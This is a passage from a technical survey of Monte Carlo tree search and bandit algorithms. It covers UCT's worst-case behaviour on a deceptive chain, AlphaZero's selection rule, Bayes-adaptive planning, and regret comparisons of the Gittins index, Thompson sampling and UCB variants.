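mⱼ₋₁^(1/4)/√mⱼ ≥ 1/d, or equivalently mⱼ₋₁ ≥ mⱼ²/d⁴.

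The search must also have left at least as often as it continued, so each state has at least twice as many visits as the next.

For d = 40, the doubling rule gives at least 2²³ visits to the state reached after 16 steps, more than twice d⁴. Applying the squaring rule 16 times on the way back to the root then gives at least 2^65536 simulations, a number with almost 20,000 digits. A full binary tree of depth 40 has only 2⁴⁰ leaves, about a trillion, so checking them one by one would be far quicker.

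The formula gives smaller numbers for shorter chains. At d = 25 it gives 2¹⁶ simulations, fewer than the 2²⁵ leaves, although applying the two rules level by level gives about 2⁴¹ simulations.

UCB1's logarithmic bonus does even worse because it grows more slowly. The squaring rule becomes mⱼ₋₁ ≥ exp(mⱼ/(2d²)). A chain of 16 steps then needs at least e³² (about 8 × 10¹³) simulations for a tree with only 65,536 leaves. For 20 steps, the bound is a tower of four exponentials.

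None of this contradicts Shah and colleagues' theorem, since the constant hidden in O(n^(−1/2)) depends on the depth. The bonus fails on the chain because it isn't a true upper confidence bound at the start. It allows for noise in the simulated totals, but not for the possibility that an action is good and the search hasn't yet found the right moves to follow it.

Coquelin and Munos suggest safer bonuses. One option is to multiply the bonus by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of levels below, which makes the upper bound valid with high probability. The regret is then of order (1+√2)^d·√n, up to a logarithm. For d = 20, that guarantee is uninformative until n is well above 10¹⁵. Another option is to run UCB on the leaves directly and give each inner state the highest bound below it. The regret then stays bounded however long the search runs, but the bound is proportional to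 the number of leaves.

If the leaves below a state are known to have similar values, a search can do much better. Coquelin and Munos's third method sets the state's upper bound to the lower of two values: the highest bound among its actions, and its average plus a confidence width and an allowance for how much its leaves can differ. The search can then drop a bad branch after sampling a few of its leaves.

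### Why practice is kinder

The chain misleads the search at every step, which is rare in real problems. Kocsis and Szepesvári tested UCT on random two-player games in which each move has a hidden value and the sum decides the winner. With two moves per position and games of up to 20 moves, the number of simulations UCT needed grew roughly like 2^(d/2), where d is the number of moves in the game. At d = 20, this was about 1,000 times fewer than the number of leaves. The growth rate is similar to that of alpha-beta, the standard exact method, which skips branches that can't affect the result. The bonus in these tests shrank faster with s at deeper levels, so the tests don't cover the exact rule in the theorem.

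Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2012), in *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods*, built artificial games in which only a few moves are critical. The time UCT took to converge grew exponentially with the depth of those moves, so a deep tree is less of a problem for UCT than a critical move far down the tree.

A player who stops early on the 40-step chain takes the first exit and loses only 0.025, so the simple regret is small even though the search has failed. But halving the reward at every exit raises the loss above 0.5, and by the same argument UCT still needs at least 2^4096 simulations.

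Orseau and Munos point out that their bounds don't apply to a search that never revisits a finished game. On the chain, such a search would use up each exit after one visit and reach the end within about d simulations. A good value function also solves the problem. If it gives the state after the first step its true value of 1, the search favors continuing from the start.

In chess, a value function can help UCT a lot but may not be enough. Ramanujan and colleagues replaced UCT's random playouts with the evaluation function of the program GNU Chess. With only 100 simulations per move, this version scored 85.5% against ordinary UCT with 10,000. But even with 50,000 simulations, it was only about as strong as an exhaustive search two moves deep with the same evaluation function. In 26 of 50 grandmaster games, they found at least one position where searches of depth two and eight disagreed strongly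 about the value of the best move. A search that averages over many continuations can easily miss such traps.

### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

The best-known tree searches used a different score and learned evaluations. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo (2016) and its successors AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero (2017), the last of which also played chess and shogi, selected the move with the highest

average value + c·P·√t/(1+s).

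Here P is the prior, the probability that a neural network assigns to the move before the search begins. At a new position, a network also estimates who will win. AlphaGo combined this estimate with the result of a quick playout, while its successors relied on the network alone. AlphaGo Zero trained its network on the results of its own searches, then used the improved network in the next round.

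Shah and colleagues note that this bonus is closer to theirs than to UCT's because it grows like a power of t. The table compares the three bonuses in a state with 10,000 visits. It keeps UCB1's √2, sets all other constants to 1, and takes c·P = 1.

| Visits to the action | UCB1 | t^(1/4)/√s | √t/(1+s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.36 | 3.16 | 9.09 |
| 100 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
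| 5,000 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

AlphaZero's bonus is much larger than UCB1's for an action the search has rarely tried and smaller for one it has tried often. Apart from a logarithm, it has the same form as the bonus that Simchi-Levi and colleagues designed to make large losses exponentially rare.

The prior determines how soon the search first tries a move. Suppose c = 2, the favourite move has a prior of 0.8 and an average value of 0.6, and an untried move counts as having value 0. A move with a prior of 0.01 then gets its first visit after about 1,050 visits to the position, and one with a prior of 0.001 after about 92,000. UCT would try both moves at the start. A good prior saves a lot of work when there are many legal moves, but if the network gives a strong move a very low prior, the search may end before trying it.

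Orseau and Munos extend the chain argument to this score, assuming equal priors for continuing and leaving. With c·P = 2 and 20 steps, the search needs at least 2²⁵⁶ simulations, compared with about a million leaves. A network that strongly favoured continuing would lead the search along the chain much sooner, so the result describes the selection rule without useful priors from its network, rather than AlphaZero as people used it.

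### When results are random

Shah and colleagues' theorem requires that each action always leads to the same next state. This is true in Go and chess, but not for a bandit player's belief states, because pulling the same arm can lead to a success or a failure.

In *Polynomial Regret Concentration of UCB for Non-Deterministic State Transitions* (2025), Cömer, Blüml and colleagues extend the analysis to random transitions with fixed probabilities. They divide each step into the choice of an action and the random move to a next state. Hoeffding's inequality shows that each next state comes up about as often as its probability implies. The action's average therefore combines the next states' averages in nearly the right proportions, and it has the power-law tail that Shah and colleagues' argument requires. The same kind of bonus then works, provided the rewards are bounded and one action is strictly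 best.

Belief states meet the condition on probabilities because the chance of success from a given belief stays the same however often the search visits it.

Cömer and colleagues also ran the search on FrozenLake, a small grid where the player slips at random. Over ten runs, the average regret and its spread fell as the number of simulations grew. The researchers suggest that a user who can estimate the smallest gap between the best and second-best action could calculate suitable constants in advance. In a new problem, however, the user is usually still trying to find that gap.

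*Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) adapts the method to a player who cares about risk as well as the average total reward. It again uses polynomial bonuses and proves convergence first for a bandit with changing rewards and then for the tree. The proof needs new steps because this player's measure of value, unlike an average, isn't linear in the rewards.

### Searching over beliefs

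Guez and colleagues applied UCT to belief states in an algorithm called Bayes-adaptive Monte-Carlo planning (BAMCP). It works for any Markov decision process with unknown transition probabilities, of which a bandit is the simplest case.

Updating the belief at every simulated step can be slow when the prior is complicated. BAMCP avoids this with root sampling. Before each simulation, it draws a success rate for every arm from the current belief and uses those rates until the simulation ends.

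Root sampling gives the correct probabilities because high success rates produce more successes. Under a uniform prior, the drawn rates average 1/2 at the root. Among the simulations in which the first pull succeeds, they average 2/3, the mean of the updated belief Beta(2, 1). The planner chooses each action from the averages stored in the tree and doesn't use the drawn rates, so it can't benefit from information that a real player wouldn't have.

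BAMCP stores each sequence of results separately. Guez and colleagues tried merging sequences that lead to the same belief, as exact planning does, but found only a marginal improvement, because UCT tends to concentrate on one of several equivalent paths anyway.

They also proved that BAMCP's estimate converges to the Bayes-optimal value, up to a chosen precision. But the proof relies on Kocsis and Szepesvári's analysis, so it has the same gap. The result by Cömer and colleagues suggests that a polynomial bonus and a fixed depth could repair it.

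The Gittins index gives the correct choice in a bandit problem, so Guez and colleagues used it to check BAMCP. The search had to choose between an arm that always pays 0.5 and a success/failure arm with various Beta beliefs, at γ = 0.95. They ran it 50 times for each belief and counted how often its choice matched the one given by the index. The search converged slowly only where the index was close to 0.5.

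One such case is Beta(17, 19), which has a mean of 0.472 and an index of 0.5044. The uncertain arm is the right choice, but taking the known arm once and playing optimally afterwards loses at most 0.0044 out of a total of about 10. If a simulation pulls the uncertain arm throughout, its discounted total has a standard deviation of about 2.3, so reducing the standard error to 0.0044 takes about 270,000 simulations. The search therefore needs more simulations as the loss from a wrong choice gets smaller.

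In a later test, Guez, Heess and colleagues took this into account in *Bayes-Adaptive Simulation-based Search with Value Function Approximation* by weighting each error by the distance between the index and the known arm's payoff. The test covered 190 beliefs about the other arm, with a success probability of 0.2 for the known arm and a discount factor of 0.99. They compared BAMCP with a search that replaces the tree with a learned value function. This search draws a few possible sets of success rates and describes each simulated history by how well each set explains it. Histories that lead to the same belief have the same description, and similar beliefs have similar descriptions, so each simulation improves the estimates for many histories. The search needed considerably fewer simulations than BAMCP to reach a given error, even with only two sets of rates, and came close to Bayes-optimal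 decisions.

Search over beliefs has a clearer advantage in problems where the player must move through several states to learn anything. In one test by Guez and colleagues, the player had to find the single rewarding square on a 10 × 10 grid. Over 2,000 steps, BAMCP earned 32.7 on average, the best of the three other Bayesian methods earned 21.8, and a method based on sparse sampling earned 10.4. BAMCP scored highest even though Guez and colleagues tuned the competitors' settings for each problem and left BAMCP's exploration constant unchanged.

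For ordinary bandits, the extra planning may help very little. *Better Optimism By Bayes* (2014) gives the example of a bandit with γ close to 1, where the Gittins index is hard to compute but many rules that don't plan ahead would do well. The paper leaves open which kinds of problem justify the computation.

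## The rules compared on the same problems

Researchers have measured how much planning helps in ordinary bandits by running the rules on the same problems. Most simulate many games and average the regret, which leaves some random error. Jacko instead calculated the exact expected regret for two success/failure arms by working backwards through every possible state, which gives even very rare runs their correct weight.

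The usual benchmark is Thompson sampling, the oldest bandit rule. The player draws one random value from their belief about each arm and pulls the arm with the highest draw. The rule is fast and works without a known horizon. With success/failure arms and a uniform prior, its long-run regret matches the Lai–Robbins lower bound, including the constant.

### Ten arms and a thousand pulls

Farias and Gutin simulated 1,000 games for each rule, with ten arms and 1,000 pulls per game. For every game, they drew new mean rewards for the arms, using a uniform distribution when rewards were success/failure and a standard normal distribution when rewards were normal with variance 1. The Bayesian rules used these distributions as priors.

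Both tests come from a paper by Russo and Van Roy, who used them to introduce information-directed sampling. That rule weighs the expected loss from a pull against how much the pull should reveal about which arm is best.

The table shows the average regret, with its standard error after the ± sign, and the computing time per game. The Gittins index and the optimistic index, which looks d pulls ahead on one arm, both use the rising discount factor described earlier.

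| Rule | Success/failure arms | Time | Normal arms | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gittins index | 17.52 ± 0.68 | hours | 47.64 ± 1.60 (formula) | 0.01 s |
| Optimistic index, d = 3 | 18.00 ± 0.64 | 0.89 s | not tested | |
| Optimistic index, d = 1 | 18.12 ± 0.65 | 0.19 s | 49.19 ± 1.61 | 0.02 s |
| Information-directed sampling | 19.03 ± 0.67 | 8.11 s | 55.83 ± 2.08 | 11.18 s |
| Bayes-UCB | 22.71 ± 0.56 | 0.05 s | 60.30 ± 1.43 | 0.02 s |
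| Thompson sampling | 27.39 ± 0.57 | 0.01 s | 67.40 ± 1.50 | 0.01 s |
| Greedy | 56.32 ± 2.36 | | 167.16 ± 9.74 | |

Looking three pulls ahead instead of one reduces regret by 0.12, and the Gittins index reduces it by 0.60. If the simulations were independent, the standard error of each difference is about 0.9, so neither gain is distinguishable from chance. Confirming a difference of 0.12 at two standard errors would take about 230,000 games per rule.

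Looking further ahead makes the scores more accurate but changes few decisions. Farias and Gutin put the error at around 15% for the one-step index and around 4% for the three-step index. But the one-step index is too high for every arm, and the player's choice depends only on which arm has the highest score. In the earlier list of sixteen Beta beliefs, the one-step index gave almost exactly the same ranking as the Gittins index.

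An approximation that distorts the ranking can lead to much higher regret. With Brezzi and Lai's formula in place of the optimistic index, the regret was 23.50 for success/failure arms and 58.54 for normal arms.

Thompson sampling's regret exceeds the one-step index's by 8.4 at the lower quartile and by 8.5 at both the median and the upper quartile, so the difference doesn't come from a few disastrous games. It is also far too large to be chance. Thompson sampling ignores both how much information a pull would provide and how many pulls remain in which to use it. On the last pull, when the best choice is the arm with the highest mean, the player still picks another arm with some probability.

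The one-step index beats information-directed sampling by about 2.5 standard errors for normal arms, but by only about one for success/failure arms, which is effectively a tie. In the success/failure test, Farias and Gutin also measured slightly higher regret for information-directed sampling than Russo and Van Roy had reported. The one-step index has a much clearer advantage in computing time, running about 40 times faster for success/failure arms and over 500 times faster for normal arms.

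### What it is worth to know the horizon

With the rising discount factor, the player doesn't need to know the horizon, but plans for the wrong length of time. In these tests the effective horizon at pull t was 100 + t, so the player planned for about 100 pulls at the start, when 1,000 remained, and for about 1,100 near the end, when almost none remained.

Farias and Gutin also tried the one-step index with a fixed discount factor. With the effective horizon set to the true 1,000 pulls, regret on success/failure arms fell from 18.12 to 16.52. This gain is larger than that from computing exact Gittins indices, but still under two standard errors. Regret was 18.69 with a horizon ten times too short and 20.14 with one ten times too long.

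For normal arms, knowing the horizon didn't help. The regret was 49.61 with the fixed discount factor and 49.19 with the rising one. A tenfold error in the horizon, in either direction, raised the fixed factor's regret to about 60, so a player who is unsure of the horizon by a factor of ten has good reason to use the rising factor.

Lattimore tested the finite-horizon index on normal rewards with 2, 5 and 10 arms and horizons of 1,000 and 10,000 pulls. One arm had mean 0 and all the others had the same lower mean, which he varied to find the gaps where each rule does worst. The index clearly beat UCB and Thompson sampling. It was also modestly better in most cases than OCUCB, a rule of his own that uses the horizon n and has the score

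average reward + √(3·ln(2n/t)/N),

where N is the number of pulls of the arm and t the number of pulls in all.

The rules that did best in these tests explore less as the end approaches, when the player has little time left to benefit from exploring. As shown earlier, the bonus in the finite-horizon index shrinks to zero, while UCB's keeps growing for an arm the player isn't pulling. OCUCB's bonus also shrinks. For an arm with 100 pulls in a game of 10,000, it falls from 0.30 at pull 1,000 to 0.14 at the last pull.

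Lattimore found that, with two arms and 2,000 pulls, the Gittins index and the Bayes-optimal policy behave almost alike, while OCUCB has lower regret than either at the worst gap but higher regret in the long run. Computing the table of exact indices took about 17 hours on eight processor cores. His closed-form approximation, which needs no table, still beat UCB and Thompson sampling and was only marginally worse than OCUCB.

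In Kaufmann's tests with two success/failure arms and 1,000 pulls, the benefit of the finite-horizon index depended on the problem. With success rates of 0.05 and 0.15, it was significantly better than KL-UCB, Bayes-UCB and Thompson sampling over 10,000 simulated games. With rates of 0.75 and 0.8, it was not. The Lai–Robbins term suggests why. It is about 136 pulls of the worse arm in the first problem and about 936 in the second, which is nearly the whole game. A better rule can gain little when the game is too short to identify the better arm reliably.

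### A hundred arms and a million pulls

Farias and Gutin also ran a larger test with 100 success/failure arms, again with uniformly distributed means, and averaged the results over 5,000 games. They left out information-directed sampling because its computing time per pull grows with the square of the number of arms.

| Pulls | Optimistic index, d = 1 | Thompson sampling | Bayes-UCB |
|---|---|---|---|
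| 200,000 | 230.5 | 284.4 | 297.9 |
| 600,000 | 268.6 | 327.4 | 354.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 287.1 | 347.7 | 380.7 |

All three rules reach the Lai–Robbins constant, so their relative differences should eventually vanish, but a million pulls is too few for that to happen. When the horizon grows from 200,000 to a million pulls, the optimistic index's lead over Thompson sampling shrinks only from 18.9% to 17.4%, and in absolute terms it grows.

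The theory of Bayesian regret is no better as a forecast. Kaufmann calculates that, for K success/failure arms with uniform priors, the lowest possible Bayesian regret eventually grows like

(K−1)/(K+1)·(ln n)².

For ten arms and 1,000 pulls, the formula gives 39, more than twice the 17.5 measured for the Gittins index. For 100 arms and a million pulls, it gives 187, well below every measured value. The formula describes a limit, and the terms it leaves out are large at both horizons.

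Thompson sampling beats Bayes-UCB here, but it was clearly worse with ten arms and 1,000 pulls. Farias and Gutin don't explain the reversal. The larger test has ten times as many arms and 100 times as many pulls per arm, so either change could be responsible. In Kaufmann's experiments, the two rules performed similarly, and each was sometimes slightly ahead.

One of those experiments used five arms with exponentially distributed rewards and ran 50,000 games of 20,000 pulls each. Bayes-UCB beat KL-UCB, as did two KL-UCB variants that replace ln t with ln(t/N) or ln(n/N). Both variants were competitive with Thompson sampling. For an arm with 50 pulls at the end of the game, ln t is 9.9 and ln(t/N) is 6.0, so the variants stop exploring that arm much sooner.

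### Short games and longer ones

A rule that does well over 60 pulls can be one of the worst over 1,200. The table gives Jacko's exact figures for expected regret at two pairs of success rates. The last three UCB rows use a bonus of √(α·ln t/N), where α = 2 gives UCB1.

| Rule | 0.7 and 0.9, 60 pulls | 0.7 and 0.9, 1,200 pulls | 0.5 and 0.7, 60 pulls | 0.5 and 0.7, 1,200 pulls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
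| Bayes-optimal | 1.85 | 2.54 | 2.30 | 4.65 |
| Knowledge gradient | 2.48 | 37.9 | 2.41 | 24.1 |
| Greedy, average reward | 2.50 | 36.6 | 3.57 | 61.9 |
| Greedy, Bayesian mean | 3.82 | 74.3 | 3.27 | 54.4 |
| UCB, α = 0.18 | 2.15 | 6.04 | 2.60 | 7.45 |
| UCB, α = 1 | 3.26 | 18.1 | 3.36 | 18.1 |
| UCB, α = 2 | 3.94 | 28.5 | 3.96 | 28.6 |

With two arms that have rates of 0.7 and 0.9, the greedy rule based on average rewards beats UCB1 until between 660 and 720 pulls, because UCB1 explores heavily at first. In a game of 60 pulls, UCB1 pulls the worse arm about 20 times, compared with 30 for an equal split. In a game of 1,200 pulls, it pulls that arm about 142 times, so the worse arm's share falls from about a third to about 12%.

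The greedy player explores little and sometimes gets stuck on the worse arm. Between 600 and 1,200 pulls, their regret rises by 17.9, or about 0.03 per pull. Each pull of the worse arm loses 0.2, so they must be on it about 15% of the time. The knowledge gradient's regret rises at nearly the same rate. That rule assigns no value to exploring an arm when one more result couldn't change which arm looks best.

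Greedy play with Bayesian means gets stuck about twice as often at these rates. Under the uniform prior, an untried arm has a mean of 0.5. If a player starts with the 0.7 arm, its estimated mean usually stays above 0.5, so the player may never try the other arm. With rates of 0.5 and 0.7, the worse arm's estimated mean is more likely to fall below 0.5, and over 1,200 pulls greedy play does better with Bayesian means than with raw averages.

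The same effect probably explains why, at rates of 0.1 and 0.3, the knowledge gradient had lower regret over moderate horizons than every other rule, including the Bayes-optimal policy. Both arms are much worse than the prior suggests, so a player disappointed by one arm readily goes back to the other. The Bayes-optimal policy is best on average over all pairs of rates, but another rule can beat it at a particular pair.

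UCB1 has almost the same regret for both pairs in the table because its bonus depends only on the numbers of pulls. The Bayes-optimal player also takes into account that rewards vary less when success rates are near 0 or 1. For rates of 0.7 and 0.9, the Bayes-optimal player's regret is 2.54, which corresponds to about 13 pulls of the worse arm in 1,200.

That figure is slightly lower than the 2.64 at 660 pulls. A longer game can have lower expected regret because the Bayes-optimal policy depends on the horizon. A player who expects more pulls tests the arms more carefully at the start, and here the extra tests add less regret than they save by making the player less likely to settle on the worse arm.

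A simple two-stage rule comes close to the optimum. In a game of n pulls, the player chooses the arm with the fewest failures for the first 2√n pulls and then plays greedily. With success rates of 0.7 and 0.9, the regret is 1.82 over 60 pulls, just below that of the Bayes-optimal policy, and 3.70 over 1,200. The first stage tests both arms while adding little regret. The worse arm fails three times as often, so keeping the failures equal gives the better arm about three quarters of the pulls, and the stage lasts only 69 pulls in a game of 1,200.

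### What these comparisons leave out

In the ten-arm and 100-arm tests, the Bayesian rules had the correct prior. A uniform prior also produces unusually high success rates. The best of ten averages 0.91, whereas an online advertiser may be choosing among rates of a few percent. Farias and Gutin cite two studies, by Chapelle and Li (2011) and by Scott (2010), in which Thompson sampling did far better than some UCB rules even with a mismatched prior. Those results don't cover the Gittins index, which uses the prior to value future information as well as to estimate the means.

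Many of the best results also depend on knowing the horizon. The Bayes-optimal policy, the finite-horizon index, OCUCB and the two-stage rule all use it, while UCB1, Bayes-UCB and Thompson sampling don't. A fixed-horizon rule can be run without a known horizon by restarting it for longer and longer periods. Besson and Kaufmann tried this in 2018 with periods that grew very fast, and Farias and Gutin report that the result was up to almost ten times worse than ordinary UCB. Comparing a rule that uses the horizon with one that doesn't therefore partly measures the value of knowing it.

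Tuned constants raise a similar problem. Jacko set the UCB constant α to 0.18 because that value performed about best in his own experiments, and he chose the length of the first stage in the two-stage rule after a small numerical study. This α is well below the range covered by the usual proofs, and it isn't safe over very long games, again because of the risk of an unlucky start. With success rates of 0.7 and 0.9, each further failure at the start of the better arm has probability 0.1 but makes the wait before UCB tries that arm again about 15 times as long. The average regret must therefore eventually grow at least about as fast as n^0.15 instead of ln n. The effect is still small at 2,400 pulls, where his tests end.

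The optimistic index also has a tuning constant, the 100 in its effective horizon of 100 + t. Farias and Gutin say that other values didn't change their conclusions. The million-pull test also used 100, so they evidently didn't tune the constant to one horizon.

The exact results cover only two arms, and the gap is 0.2 in all four pairs that Jacko studied over moderate horizons. Simulations can handle more arms but easily miss rare, large losses. If one game in 10,000 loses 5,000, the average regret rises by 0.5, which is about the measured difference between the one-step index and the Gittins index. A test of 1,000 games has about a 90% chance of including no such game.
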